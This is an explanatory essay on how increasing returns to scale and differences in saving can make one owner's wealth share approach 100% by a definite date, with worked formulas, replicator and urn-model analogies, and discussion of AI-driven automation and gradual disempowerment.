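# Increasing returns to scale and finite-time takeover in wealth share dynamics

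## Wealth shares, growth rates and returns to scale

An actor's wealth share is its wealth or output divided by the total for all actors, where an actor may be a household, a firm or a country. If every actor grows at the same rate, shares stay constant. An actor that grows slightly faster than the rest gains share slowly, over generations. If an actor's growth rate increases with its size, its share can approach 100% by a definite date, which is called a finite-time takeover.

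Much of the recent interest in that case comes from an argument about AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they need human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, voting and consumer choice become less effective, and each loss makes the next one harder to resist. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop it. The outcome could be relative disempowerment, where people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, or absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs.

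If AI systems do obey their owners, though, the income from AI still goes to the people who own the capital, even after wages disappear. Davidson makes roughly this reply in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, arguing that the economics point towards a heavy concentration of power among humans and give little reason to expect all humans to lose it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, admits in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025) that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how human owners would fail to keep even a small rent. As a counterexample, he cites the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

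That dispute is hard to settle, but arithmetic can help answer a narrower question within it. Some owners of AI capital will spend their income and others will reinvest it. How fast do the spenders' wealth shares fall, and what would make the fall sudden?

Trammell and Patel (2025) point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that accumulation by the rich used to correct itself, because more capital per worker lowered the return on capital and raised wages. Once machines can do all the work, that correction goes away. Inequality would then settle at some high level only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same rate of return. Otherwise almost everything "eventually" belongs to the richest and most patient. This makes the direction fairly clear but not the timing, which depends heavily on which condition fails.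 Unequal saving alone can produce a fixed gap in growth rates, whereas the gap keeps widening if the rate of return rises with the size of the fortune.

### Shares when growth rates are constant

If two owners hold 60 and 40 units of wealth, their wealth shares are 60% and 40%, and the share ratio (R), the leader's wealth divided by the follower's, is 1.5. At a 99:1 split, R is 99, which is a reasonable threshold for near-total dominance.

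An owner's growth rate is the yearly increase as a fraction of current size, so a fortune of 100 that is adding 3 a year is growing at 3%. The doubling time (D) is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by that rate: about 23 years at 3%, and 2.3 years at 30%. (These figures assume continuous compounding.)

If the leader grows at a constant rate g₁ and the follower at a constant rate g₂, the ratio after t years is

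R(t) = R(0) × e^((g₁ − g₂)t)

If the growth rates are equal, the exponent is zero and R stays constant. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of an American economy eight times the size of the British one. If both grow at the same exponential rate, the American economy is still eight times as large a century later.

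If the leader's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster, the split takes 419 years to go from 60:40 to 99:1. R has to rise 66-fold, from 1.5 to 99, and the natural logarithm of 66 is 4.19, which divided by 0.01 gives 419. The leader's share passes 80% after one century, 92% after two and 97% after three. Getting from 99% to 99.9% takes about another 230 years, and the share never reaches 100%.

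In this calculation, the time two owners take to separate depends only on the difference between their growth rates. Owners whose wealth grows at 31% and 30% take just as long to separate as owners whose wealth grows at 3% and 2%, so faster growth across the whole economy does not by itself make them separate sooner.

| Gap in growth rates, in percentage points a year | Time from 60:40 to 99:1 |
|---|---|
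| 0.5 | 838 years |
| 1 | 419 years |
| 5 | 84 years |
| 10 | 42 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years |
| 419 | 1 year |

The row for five points covers a simple version of the spenders and savers. If capital earns 5% a year, and one owner reinvests all of that income while the other spends all of it, their growth rates differ by five points and the spender's share falls to 1% in 84 years. That is one long lifetime, so the change is gradual but not negligible.

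This kind of slow divergence has happened between countries. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. A constant gap in growth rates of roughly 0.7 percentage points a year would produce that change.

A follower can also get much richer while its share falls. In the 419-year example, a follower growing at 2% ends up with 1% of the total and more than 4,000 times its original wealth. This disempowerment is purely relative, and whether it is a disaster depends on what the leader can do with the other 99%.

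For the whole process to take only a year, the leader would have to double about six more times than the follower, so its wealth relative to the follower's would double every two months. A fixed gap in growth rates that large is hard to believe. A gap that starts small and widens as the leader pulls ahead could more plausibly produce the same result, and the usual explanation for such a gap is increasing returns to scale.

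### Returns to scale

Returns to scale describe what happens to output when a producer increases all its inputs in the same proportion. Say a factory with 10 workers and 10 machines makes 100 computers a week, and its owner doubles both inputs. If output rises to 200, returns to scale are constant. If it rises to 220, they are increasing, and if it rises only to 180, they are diminishing.

Constant returns are the natural starting point because of what economists call the replication argument. As Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer*, a firm can always double production by building an identical factory across the street and staffing it in the same way. It does not have to invent the computer again. Machines and workers are rival goods, meaning that one producer's use of them prevents another's, whereas the design is nonrival, so any number of factories can use it at once. Doubling the rival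 inputs therefore doubles output if the design is unchanged, and more than doubles it if the design also improves. So production has increasing returns to objects and ideas together, a result that Jones credits to the economist Paul Romer.

Increasing returns to scale imply that larger producers grow faster only under further assumptions, chiefly about which inputs the owner can accumulate. Returns to scale concern how much output a given set of inputs yields, whereas a growth rate is how quickly the producer's size changes.

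In the simplest case, capital is the only input and the owner reinvests a fixed fraction of output. If output is proportional to capital, growth theorists call this the AK model, after its production function Y = AK. Jones gives its growth rate as sA − δ, where s is the fraction invested, A is output per unit of capital and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. With s at 20%, A at 0.3 and δ at 3%, capital grows at 3% a year whether the owner has one machine or a million, because the growth rate doesn't depend on the amount of capital. An owner with a higher s grows faster permanently, but the gap between two owners' growth rates stays fixed as long as their saving rates do.

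If output rises as capital to the power 1.1 and capital does not wear out, increasing returns do make the growth rate rise with size. Each doubling of capital raises the growth rate by about 7%, so the larger owner pulls away at an increasing pace.

When production also uses labour, increasing returns to scale don't guarantee that an owner's growth rate rises with size. Suppose output is proportional to K^0.5 × L^0.7, where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling both multiplies output by 2.3, so returns to scale are increasing. But if the owner can accumulate capital and cannot get more labour, doubling capital multiplies output by only 1.41. Output per unit of capital falls by 29% with every doubling, so at a fixed saving rate growth slows as the owner gets bigger. In a 2021 report on AI and growth, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used the same distinction to explain how automation could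 produce explosive growth by creating increasing returns to capital and technology alone, without more workers.

Technology does not settle the matter either, because new ideas may get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work through an economy with a fixed population, in which output is proportional to A × K^α and technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^(−β) × K^ξ. The exponent β captures how much harder research becomes as technology advances, and ξ captures how much extra capital speeds it up. When capital keeps pace with output, it grows as A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting that into the research equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to

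A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

With illustrative values of α = 1/3 and ξ = 1/2, the first term of the exponent is 0.75. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology raises its growth rate by 19%. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate rises as a power of size and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If β is 0.75, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If β is 1, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 16%, so the rate falls gradually toward zero. All three cases have the same production function, with increasing returns to technology and capital together, but growth accelerates only when β is 0.5.

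### Own size and common size

Even hyperbolic growth need not move anyone's share. It depends on whose size the growth rate responds to.

One possibility is that growth rates depend on the size of the whole economy. Open Philanthropy, in an essay on long-run economic history, suggests that a larger world economy has more capacity to innovate and so may double faster. If everybody can use the innovations, everybody's growth rate rises. The common exponent (c) measures how strongly every actor's growth rate rises with the size of the total. If c is positive and there is no other difference between them, the owners of 60 and 40 both accelerate without limit, and their wealth is still split 60:40 when the formula diverges.

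The other possibility is the actor's own size. The own-size exponent (p) measures how strongly an actor's growth rate rises with its own wealth W, in the law

dW/dt = aW^(1+p)

where a is a constant that sets the overall speed. At p = 0 this is ordinary exponential growth. At p = 1 the growth rate is proportional to size, so if the owner of 40 is growing at 2%, the owner of 60 is growing at 3%. That is the same one-point gap as before, but it doesn't stay at one point. After about 17 years the leader has 120 and is growing at 6%, while the follower has 60 and is growing at 3%. The leader's formula reaches infinity after about 33 years, with the follower's wealth still finite, where the constant gap needed 419 years just to reach 99:1.

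Increasing returns do not by themselves determine which exponent they affect. A new design raises only the growth rate of the firm that paid for it if the firm keeps it private, but it raises everyone's growth rate if it leaks.

### The premises of a finite-time takeover

For a leader's share to approach 100% by a definite date, several conditions must all hold. Many of those below come from Forethought's list of objections to the idea that one country could outgrow the world.

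1. The leader's growth rate must rise with its own size, and go on doing so as it gets larger. If p is zero, the centuries in the table above return.

2. The leader must be larger than its rivals combined, in so far as they trade with one another. Trade makes the bloc the unit that grows. In Forethought's example the United States, with about 25% of world output, could not outgrow the other 75% if those countries formed a bloc. A leader that does have more than half must also be able to manage with less trade, since no country now makes everything it needs.

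3. The gains must stay with their owner. Taxes can take them, heirs can spend them, and competition between suppliers can hand them to customers.

4. Rivals must be unable to copy the leader. Diffusion, the spread of technology from the actor that developed it to others, let Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. Forethought treats this as the most serious of its objections.

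5. Rivals must be unable to fight back, whether by force or through law and politics. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis, so its conclusions take this premise for granted.

6. Physical limits must not stop the process first. From a 60:40 start the leader has to fit in about six more doublings than the follower before it runs short of land, energy or ways to build faster. A leader that hits the ceiling on technology too early stops growing, and Forethought expects the others then to catch up, unless the leader has used its advantage to seize new resources in the meantime.

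## Why shares diverge in finite time when growth rises with size

Suppose two actors both obey the law dW/dt = aW^(1+p), with the same a and the same positive p, but the leader starts with more wealth. They don't trade, copy each other's technology or pay each other wages, and neither runs short of anything. Real actors are never this isolated, but the case has an exact solution that shows where the definite date comes from.

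### The solution for two actors

To solve the law, divide both sides by W^(1+p), so that everything involving wealth is on one side, and integrate from the start to time t. The result is

W(t)^(−p) = W(0)^(−p) − pat

As wealth grows, W^(−p) shrinks, reaching zero when wealth is infinite. Under the equation, W^(−p) falls linearly with time, so wealth becomes infinite at a finite date.

To find the date for the leader, write L₀ for its starting wealth and g for its initial growth rate, which is aL₀^p. Substituting gives

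L(t) = L₀ × (1 − pgt)^(−1/p)

The bracket reaches zero, and the formula infinity, at

T = 1/(pg)

With p = 1 and g at 3% a year, this gives the 33 years in the earlier example.

Adding up the doubling times gives the same date. Each doubling of wealth multiplies the growth rate by 2^p, so each doubling takes 2^(−p) times as long as the one before. If p = 0.5 and wealth would double in 25 years at its initial growth rate, the first doubling takes 21 years, because the growth rate rises along the way. The next three take 15, 10.6 and 7.5 years. Since each doubling time is the same fraction of the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 72 years.

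The follower starts with less wealth, so its W^(−p) starts higher than the leader's, by a factor of R₀^p, where R₀ is the share ratio at the start. It falls at the same speed. In units of L₀^(−p), the leader's value at time t is 1 − t/T and the follower's is R₀^p − t/T. Dividing the second by the first gives the share ratio:

R^p = (R₀^p − t/T) / (1 − t/T)

At T the bottom of the fraction reaches zero while the top is still positive, so the ratio goes to infinity and the leader's share to 100%. Rearranging for t gives the time at which the ratio reaches any chosen value R:

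t = T × (R^p − R₀^p) / (R^p − 1)

The last step brings in the growth factor G, the leader's wealth divided by its starting wealth. From the formula for L(t), 1 − t/T equals G^(−p). Subtracting 1 from both sides of the equation for R^p, and then replacing 1 − t/T, gives

R^p − 1 = (R₀^p − 1) × G^p

The factor by which the leader must grow to reach a given split depends only on p and the starting ratio, because a, g and t do not appear in this formula. If everything runs ten times faster, the leader reaches 99:1 in a tenth of the time but must still grow by the same factor. A ceiling on growth can therefore block a takeover however fast the process runs.

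### From 60:40 to 99:1

With p = 0.5 and a 25-year initial doubling time, g is 2.77% a year and T is 72.1 years. The square roots of 99 and 1.5 are 9.95 and 1.22, so

t = 72.1 × (9.95 − 1.22) / (9.95 − 1) = 70.3 years

G^0.5 = (9.95 − 1) / (1.2247 − 1) = 39.8, so G is about 1,600

The leader has to become about 1,600 times as rich as it was. The follower grows as well, by a factor of 24.

| Year | Leader's share | Share ratio (R) | Growth factor (G) | Leader's current doubling time |
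|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.5 | 1 | 25 years |
| 25 | 64% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 16 years |
| 50 | 75% | 3.0 | 11 | 7.7 years |
| 60 | 85% | 5.5 | 35 | 4.2 years |
| 65 | 91% | 10.7 | 102 | 2.5 years |
| 70.3 | 99% | 99 | 1,586 | 7.5 months |

The ratio doubles over the first 50 years, then rises 33-fold over the next 20. About half of the six doublings across the full 70 years come in the last five. By year 25 the leader's share has risen by four percentage points, which looks much like the slow divergence that a constant gap in growth rates produces. The gap starts at about half a percentage point a year, and if it stayed constant, the same total rise in the ratio would take more than 800 years.

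The end is abrupt because the follower trails the leader by a fixed time while the leader's growth speeds up. In this model an actor's growth depends only on its own size, so when the follower's wealth reaches 60, after 16 years, it starts to repeat what the leader did from year 0 and stays exactly 16 years behind. The ratio of their shares is therefore the factor by which the leader has grown over the past 16 years. If growth is exponential, that factor is constant and so is the ratio. If growth speeds up, the factor keeps rising, and the ratio rises with it. At T, when the leader's formula diverges, the follower is 30 times as rich as when it started, and its own formula would not diverge until year 88.

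### Coexistence, the fittest and the most common

Biologists studying the origin of life analyzed the same law to learn which kinds of self-copying molecule, or replicator, would survive alongside others. According to Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith described replicators by dx/dt = kx^q, where x is the concentration of a molecule and k is how well it copies itself. Their q is 1 + p. The result is "survival of everybody" when q is below 1, survival of the fittest when it equals 1, and "survival of the common" when it is above 1.

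Molecules that copy themselves without help or hindrance from one another multiply exponentially (p = 0). *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators* (Piñero and Solé, 2018) also lists a parabolic case, with growth proportional to x^(1/2), or p = −0.5. There, a strand tends to stick to its own copy, and a stuck pair can't replicate, so growth per molecule slows as abundance rises. In the hyperbolic case, two molecules have to cooperate to make a third, so growth is proportional to x², or p = 1. The paper's blow-up date for hyperbolic growth, one over the initial growth rate, is T = 1/(pg) with p = 1.

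When p is negative, actors with the same constant a converge toward equal shares. Two that start at 60:40, with p = −0.5 and a 25-year doubling time for the leader, are at 54:46 after a century and nearly equal after a thousand years. If their constants differ, the better replicator ends up with the larger share, but the other survives. Karev and Koonin show that the final frequencies are proportional to k^(1/(1−q)). When q = 1/2, this is k², so a molecule with twice the k of its only competitor ends up four times as common, with 80% of the total. In *From Replicators to Reproducers* (1997), Szathmáry and Maynard Smith argued that the first replicators grew in this way, and that the variety this preserved mattered for the later evolution of life.

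When p is zero, the actor with the larger constant eventually takes over, however small it starts. If the constants are equal, the shares never change.

When p is positive, the outcome depends on both initial size and the growth constant a. Each actor has its own blow-up date, 1/(p × a × W₀^p), and the actor with the earlier date wins. A follower can beat the leader only if its constant is more than R₀^p times the leader's. Starting from a 60:40 split, the follower's constant must be more than about 22% larger at p = 0.5 and 50% larger at p = 1. From 99:1 at p = 1, it must be more than 99 times as large. "Victory of the most common" is therefore a slight simplification, though it becomes more accurate as the lead grows. *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* (Mariano and Fontanari, 2024) describes the result as a "once-forever" decision: once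 a hyperbolic type has taken over, a rare newcomer can't displace it, even if far more efficient.

Mariano and Fontanari's model also shows that one type can take over without any quantity reaching infinity. The model keeps the total number of replicators constant, as in a vessel with an outflow, and the threshold for winning is the same as under free growth with p = 1. The leader's share approaches 100% but doesn't reach it in finite time. When the total is free to grow, the shares of hyperbolic replicators pass through the same sequence of values, but at a rate proportional to the total raised to the power p. Suppose the larger type starts with a 60% share and a growth rate of 3% a year. It takes 33 years to reach 99% under free growth and about 127 years if the total is fixed. The advantage of size decides who wins in both cases, but growth in the total shortens the last stage of the takeover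 to a few years.

The three-way classification can fail when competitors follow different growth laws. In *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*, Sakref and Rivoire (2024) point out that a sub-exponential species can sometimes drive out an exponential one. The analogy with wealth therefore works best when all actors have the same p.

### The general condition for a blow-up

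Nothing guarantees that growth follows a power of size. For a general law dW/dt = f(W), the time an actor needs to add a small amount dW is dW/f(W), so the time it needs to climb from W₀ to infinity is

T = ∫ dW/f(W), taken from W₀ to infinity

The formula reaches infinity at a definite date if and only if the integral converges. For f(W) = aW^(1+p), the integral is 1/(pg) when p is positive, as before, and infinite when p is zero or negative. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls convergence of the integral the blow-up condition and also requires f to stay positive at all larger sizes, since an actor that stops growing at some size never gets past it.

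Ord points out that because the condition concerns the whole range of sizes, measurements over a limited range cannot show whether a process will blow up. Faster growth at one size can offset slow growth at another. Three successive months of 10%, 20% and 30% growth look hyperbolic, but if the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the quantity grows only as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. An estimate of p from historical data has the same weakness when extrapolated to fortunes or economies a thousand times larger than any in the data.

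Mathematicians have found the same threshold in models that include chance. Units of wealth (or customers, or balls dropped into bins) arrive one at a time, and each goes to an actor with probability proportional to f(n), where n is the number of units the actor already has. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) gives a short proof that one actor eventually receives every new unit if the sum of 1/f(n) over all n is finite. The proof lets each actor grow separately, with a random wait averaging 1/f(n) before its next unit. If the sum is finite, each actor would collect infinitely many units in a finite time. When the first actor does so, the others still have only finitely many, so from some point on every new unit goes to the first.

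Luck matters mostly at the start. Oliveira finds that a clear leader may take a long time to emerge, but that an actor holding 52% of a large initial total will almost certainly never fall to 51%.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, describe what happens just below the threshold. If f(n) rises faster than n but the sum of 1/f(n) is still infinite, the leader's share tends to 100%, while its rivals keep gaining units forever, but more and more rarely. The rivals form a hierarchy, in which the second-largest actor also dwarfs the third. If f(n) is proportional to n, every actor keeps a lasting share whose size depends on early luck. If f(n) is a lower power of n, the shares even out.

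All these results depend on the actors being isolated. *Wages and Capital returns in a generalized Pólya urn* (Gottfried and Großkinsky, 2024) models an economy where a fixed fraction of each new unit of wealth is paid as wages and the rest goes to owners of capital, with an advantage for the larger owner. Any positive wage fraction prevents complete monopoly, however strong that advantage is. If wages are 20% of new wealth and the follower earns half of them, its share of wealth settles above 10%. One owner can still end up with a share of wealth far above its share of wages, but an ongoing transfer that grows with total wealth is enough to keep the ratio between owners finite.

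### When growth rises with the logarithm of size

The borderline case has a practical interpretation. Suppose an actor's growth rate rises by the same amount with every doubling of its size, rather than by the same proportion. Then the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of wealth:

dW/dt = aW ln W

Let x stand for ln W. The growth rate of W is the rate of change of x, so the law becomes dx/dt = ax, which is ordinary exponential growth. The logarithm of wealth grows exponentially, and wealth itself grows as an exponential of an exponential. The logarithm of the share ratio is the difference between the two actors' logarithms, and both grow at the rate a, so

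ln R(t) = ln R₀ × e^(at)

The ratio rises without limit and at an increasing pace, but it stays finite at every date because the integral of 1/(W ln W) diverges.

This law gives a very different result for the 60:40 example, and the result depends on the unit of wealth because growth is zero at a size of one unit. If the leader has 60 units and starts with the same 25-year doubling time, the split takes about 360 years to reach 99:1, and the leader must grow by a factor of more than 10^18. Its share reaches 99.99% about a century later. Growth that accelerates indefinitely can therefore be too slow to produce a near-total takeover before the leader reaches any realistic limit on size.

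Ord argues that this case is less contrived than it looks. If the number of researchers is proportional to A, and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another, progress is proportional to A log A. A also stays finite at every date under slightly steeper laws, such as A log A log(log A), but raising the last factor to any power above one makes A diverge in finite time. Every power law that gives faster than exponential growth diverges in finite time. Some other laws give faster than exponential growth without diverging in finite time, but their range is narrow as long as growth is continuous.

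### Feedback takes time

Growth isn't continuous, though, which is Ord's main objection to models that diverge at a definite date. He writes about AI systems that help build their successors, but the argument applies to any process in which gains have to be made before anyone can reinvest them. For example, a firm has to build a factory before it can spend the factory's profits. The generation time is the time from one improvement to the next in such a loop.

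If the generation time is fixed, blow-up cannot occur, however much each generation adds. Only finitely many generations pass before any given date, and each contributes a finite amount, so the total is finite.

Suppose two actors start with wealth of 60 and 40, and each actor's wealth W rises by W²/100 per generation, which is the discrete version of p = 1. Under the continuous formula, the leader's wealth reaches infinity after 1.7 generations. In discrete steps, the leader goes from 60 to 96, 188, 542, 3,482, 124,725 and then about 156 million, while the follower goes from 40 to 56, 87, 164, 432, 2,294 and then about 55,000. The share ratio passes 99 in the sixth generation, when it jumps from 54 to more than 2,800. Once the numbers are large, each generation roughly squares the ratio, so its logarithm doubles, as in the logarithmic case. A fixed generation time therefore replaces the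 definite end date with exponential growth in the logarithm of the ratio.

For a quantity to blow up in finite time, its generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy it because they add up to 1, but 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. The quantity must also grow without bound over infinitely many generations, and adding one unit each time is enough for that. Ord proves that these two conditions are together necessary and sufficient, so even enormous increases per generation cannot compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly.

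In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process whose growth rate rises with size. If AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so the whole infinite series takes four years.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that real generation times can get close to zero. Some loops are very short, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around it, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the current machines for printing chips would take decades. The doubling time, which is easily confused with the generation time, can fall towards zero while the generation time stays fixed, because each turn of the loop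 brings more doublings.

If the generation time reaches a floor and each generation then multiplies the total by a fixed factor, growth settles into a fast exponential. Once a leader and a follower have both reached the same maximum growth rate, their shares stop diverging. In the worked example the follower is 16 years behind, so the final ratio between them is the factor by which the leader grows in 16 years at the maximum rate. At 10% a year that ratio is only about 5:1, and reaching 99:1 requires a maximum rate of about 28% a year.

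### What remains of the finite date

The power law therefore has to fail before the date T, so T is not a forecast of when one actor will own everything. The formula can still be accurate up to 99:1 or some other finite ratio, depending on how the generation time compares with the doubling time.

In the 70-year example, the leader's doubling time at 99:1 is seven and a half months. If one turn of the loop takes a month, the continuous formula should remain a good approximation well past that point. If a turn takes five years, the formula becomes unreliable around year 58, when the doubling time has fallen to five years and the leader has 82%. Growth may still speed up after that, but over fewer turns, and the leader reaches 99:1 later than the formula predicts. "Finite-time takeover" then means very fast divergence, with an approximate date for 99:1 but none for 100%.

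## How differences in saving change shares when growth speeds up for everyone

The gap between two owners' growth rates can also widen when size gives no advantage. Suppose everyone earns the same return on capital, but one owner reinvests all of that income and the other reinvests half. At a return of 3%, their wealth grows at 3% and 1.5% a year, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. If the return rises to 30% for everyone, the gap becomes 15 points.

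*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which growth could speed up for everyone. Accumulating data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but each makes the other more useful, and accumulating both makes output grow without bound by a finite date. The model has a single representative household, so there are no wealth shares to compare. If it had two households with different saving rates, their shares would drift apart, and would do so faster as the economy's growth sped up.

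### Shares depend on growth, not on dates

Set the own-size exponent p to zero, and let r(t) be the return that everyone earns at time t. An owner who reinvests a fraction s of income then has a growth rate of s × r(t). (Income here is net of depreciation, and neither owner earns wages.)

Over any period, the logarithm of the leader's growth factor G is s₁ times the accumulated return, meaning r(t) added up over the period. The logarithm of the follower's growth factor is s₂ times the same accumulated return. The follower therefore grows by a factor of G^(s₂/s₁), and dividing one by the other gives the share ratio:

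R = R₀ × G^(1 − s₂/s₁)

For fixed saving rates, the split depends only on how much the leader has grown, since neither the date nor the return appears in this formula.

If the follower saves half as much as the leader, the exponent is 0.5. Moving from 60:40 to 99:1 raises R 66-fold, so the leader's wealth has to grow by a factor of 66², or 4,356. That is about 12.1 doublings, which take 302 years at a constant 25 years each. The follower ends up 66 times as rich as it started.

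If the common exponent c is 0.5, everyone's growth rate rises with the square root of the economy's total size. The same 12 doublings then fit into 80 years, or 3.2 initial doubling times.

| Leader's share | Growth factor (G) | Year, with constant growth | Year, with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 4 | 50 | 38 |
| 90% | 36 | 129 | 66 |
| 95% | 160 | 183 | 74 |
| 99% | 4,356 | 302 | 80 |
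| 99.9% | 444,000 | 469 | 81 |

With c = 0.5 the formula reaches infinity in year 81, and the leader's share approaches 100% by then. This is a finite-time takeover with p = 0, so it is an exception to the first premise in the earlier list. The leader's growth rate need not rise with its own size if the leader saves more and growth speeds up for everyone. Ord's objection about generation times still applies, because the leader is doubling every six months by the time the ratio reaches 99:1.

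The eventual leader doesn't have to start out ahead, either. An owner who starts with 1% of all wealth and saves at twice the rate of the owner of the other 99% will eventually hold 99%, but only after doubling their own wealth about 27 times.

Small differences in saving matter much less. If the follower saves 90% as much as the leader, getting from 60:40 to 99:1 takes 60 doublings, or growth by a factor of more than 10^18. A physical limit would probably stop the process first.

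A flat tax on capital income multiplies both growth rates by the same factor. If neither owner gets the revenue back, the tax makes every row of the table occur later but doesn't change the shares at each level of G. To change those shares, a tax has to fall more heavily on the owner whose share is rising, or its revenue has to go disproportionately to the other owner.

All of this assumes that people spend a fixed fraction of their income. In the simplest textbook model of saving, with logarithmic utility, they instead spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, set by their impatience. Each owner's wealth then grows at r minus their spending rate, so the gap between two owners' growth rates doesn't depend on r. For example, American law requires many foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel expect this minimum to become "close to meaningless" once interest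 rates are many times higher, and it would hardly slow a foundation's growth. But the foundation's wealth would still grow five percentage points a year slower than that of an owner who spends nothing. Its share would fall to 1% in 84 years, like the spender's in the earlier example, however fast growth becomes.

Much therefore depends on how spending changes when returns jump. A household that spends a fixed sum would save nearly all of its income once that income had grown a hundredfold, and its growth rate would approach the leader's.

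### When thrift beats size

Both exponents can operate at once. If Y is the total economy and b a constant, each owner's growth rate is

s × b × Y^c × W^p

Every owner's rate contains the same factor, bY^c. It works like the speed of a clock: as it rises, events come sooner, but in the same order and with the same shares. On that clock each owner follows the own-size law from the previous section, with s in place of a, and the solution is

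R^p − s₂/s₁ = (R₀^p − s₂/s₁) × G^p

This formula reduces to the earlier one for R and G when saving rates are equal, and to the one for saving alone as p approaches zero.

The leader pulls away only if the bracket on the right is positive, so R₀ must exceed (s₂/s₁)^(1/p). To stay ahead, a leader who saves half as much as the follower needs more than twice the follower's starting wealth at p = 1, more than four times at p = 0.5, and about a thousand times at p = 0.1. At p = 0, no head start is large enough.

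Suppose p = 0.5 and a leader with three times the follower's wealth saves half as much as the follower. The follower overtakes once the leader's wealth has grown about 14-fold. If the leader is also the better saver, its size and saving advantages reinforce each other. Starting from 60:40, with p = 0.5 and a follower who saves half as much as the leader, the leader reaches 99:1 after its wealth grows 170-fold. It would need to grow about 1,600-fold with the size advantage alone and 4,356-fold with the saving advantage alone.

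### Saving after full automation

In their essay, Trammell and Patel apply this kind of reasoning to an economy run by machines. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that large fortunes tend to outgrow the economy because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

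Their argument depends first on capital becoming a good substitute for labour, whereas historically the two have been complements. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Full automation in their sense requires abundant capital and a close machine-made substitute for every good, but it doesn't require people to stop working.

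Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, is less sure that the substitutes will be close enough. In Patel's June 2026 interview with him and Trammell, he describes an experiment in which people paid much more for a one-off art print by a human than for one by an AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, but the price of the AI print didn't change. Imas attributes this to a taste for connection with a particular person. If that taste is widespread, people could tire of machine-made goods and spend most of their income on each other's services.

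Trammell has two replies. The first is that people keep inventing new things to buy. Singers still get a negligible share of spending, though a Mongolian economist of the distant past might have expected everyone to get their fill of yogurt and yurts and spend the rest on singers. The second is that if some owners always want more capital, because they want to explore the universe, say, they have more reason to save than owners who eventually have enough. Those who save more end up with most of the wealth, and the economy then produces what they want. So the typical person's tastes may not matter much in the long run, provided these unusual owners' wealth can keep compounding for long enough. Imas doesn't dispute that a few such owners could be enough if wealth is that concentrated, but thinks a pure taste for accumulation is unusual.

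The argument also requires that the return on capital eventually stop falling as capital accumulates. Robots that build more robots would meet this condition, since each new robot could add as much output as the last. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that easy substitution of capital for labour makes capital's share of income rise but does not by itself take it to 100%. For the share to approach 100% while labour keeps some value, capital must grow without bound, so its return must exceed depreciation plus the reward savers require, however much capital accumulates. Fast progress raises depreciation by making machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers require 3%, the return must stay above 33%. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

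The 33% figure is probably too pessimistic, because it counts the loss on old machines but not the gain that causes it: the same money now buys better ones. Albrecht recognizes that cheaper investment would lower the hurdle. It seems right to measure any claim about a 100% capital share against the broader point about "forever", and land or energy could bring the return down even if labour doesn't. Trammell and Patel put the share of income going to natural resources at about 5% and expect it to stay low for a long time before the world fills up with solar panels and robot factories. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, says in Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode *Basil Halperin* that it isn't clear how quickly this share would rise.

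The split between owners, though, can become lopsided without capital growing forever. If the follower reinvests half as large a fraction of income as the leader, a hundredfold expansion moves the split from 60:40 to 94:6, and a 4,356-fold expansion moves it to 99:1. The final split depends on how many doublings happen before returns fall, which neither essay estimates.

When the price of robots is falling, the return on owning them depends on the good used to measure it. Trammell points out in the interview that if one robot could become 100 robots in a year, the interest rate measured in robots would be enormous, while the price of a robot might be collapsing. Measured in haircuts or ballet tickets, the return could be modest. But if both owners hold robots and each reinvests a fixed fraction of what the robots make, their shares depend on the growth in the number of robots. The owner who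 reinvests less could therefore lose share quickly even if the economy's measured growth was unremarkable.

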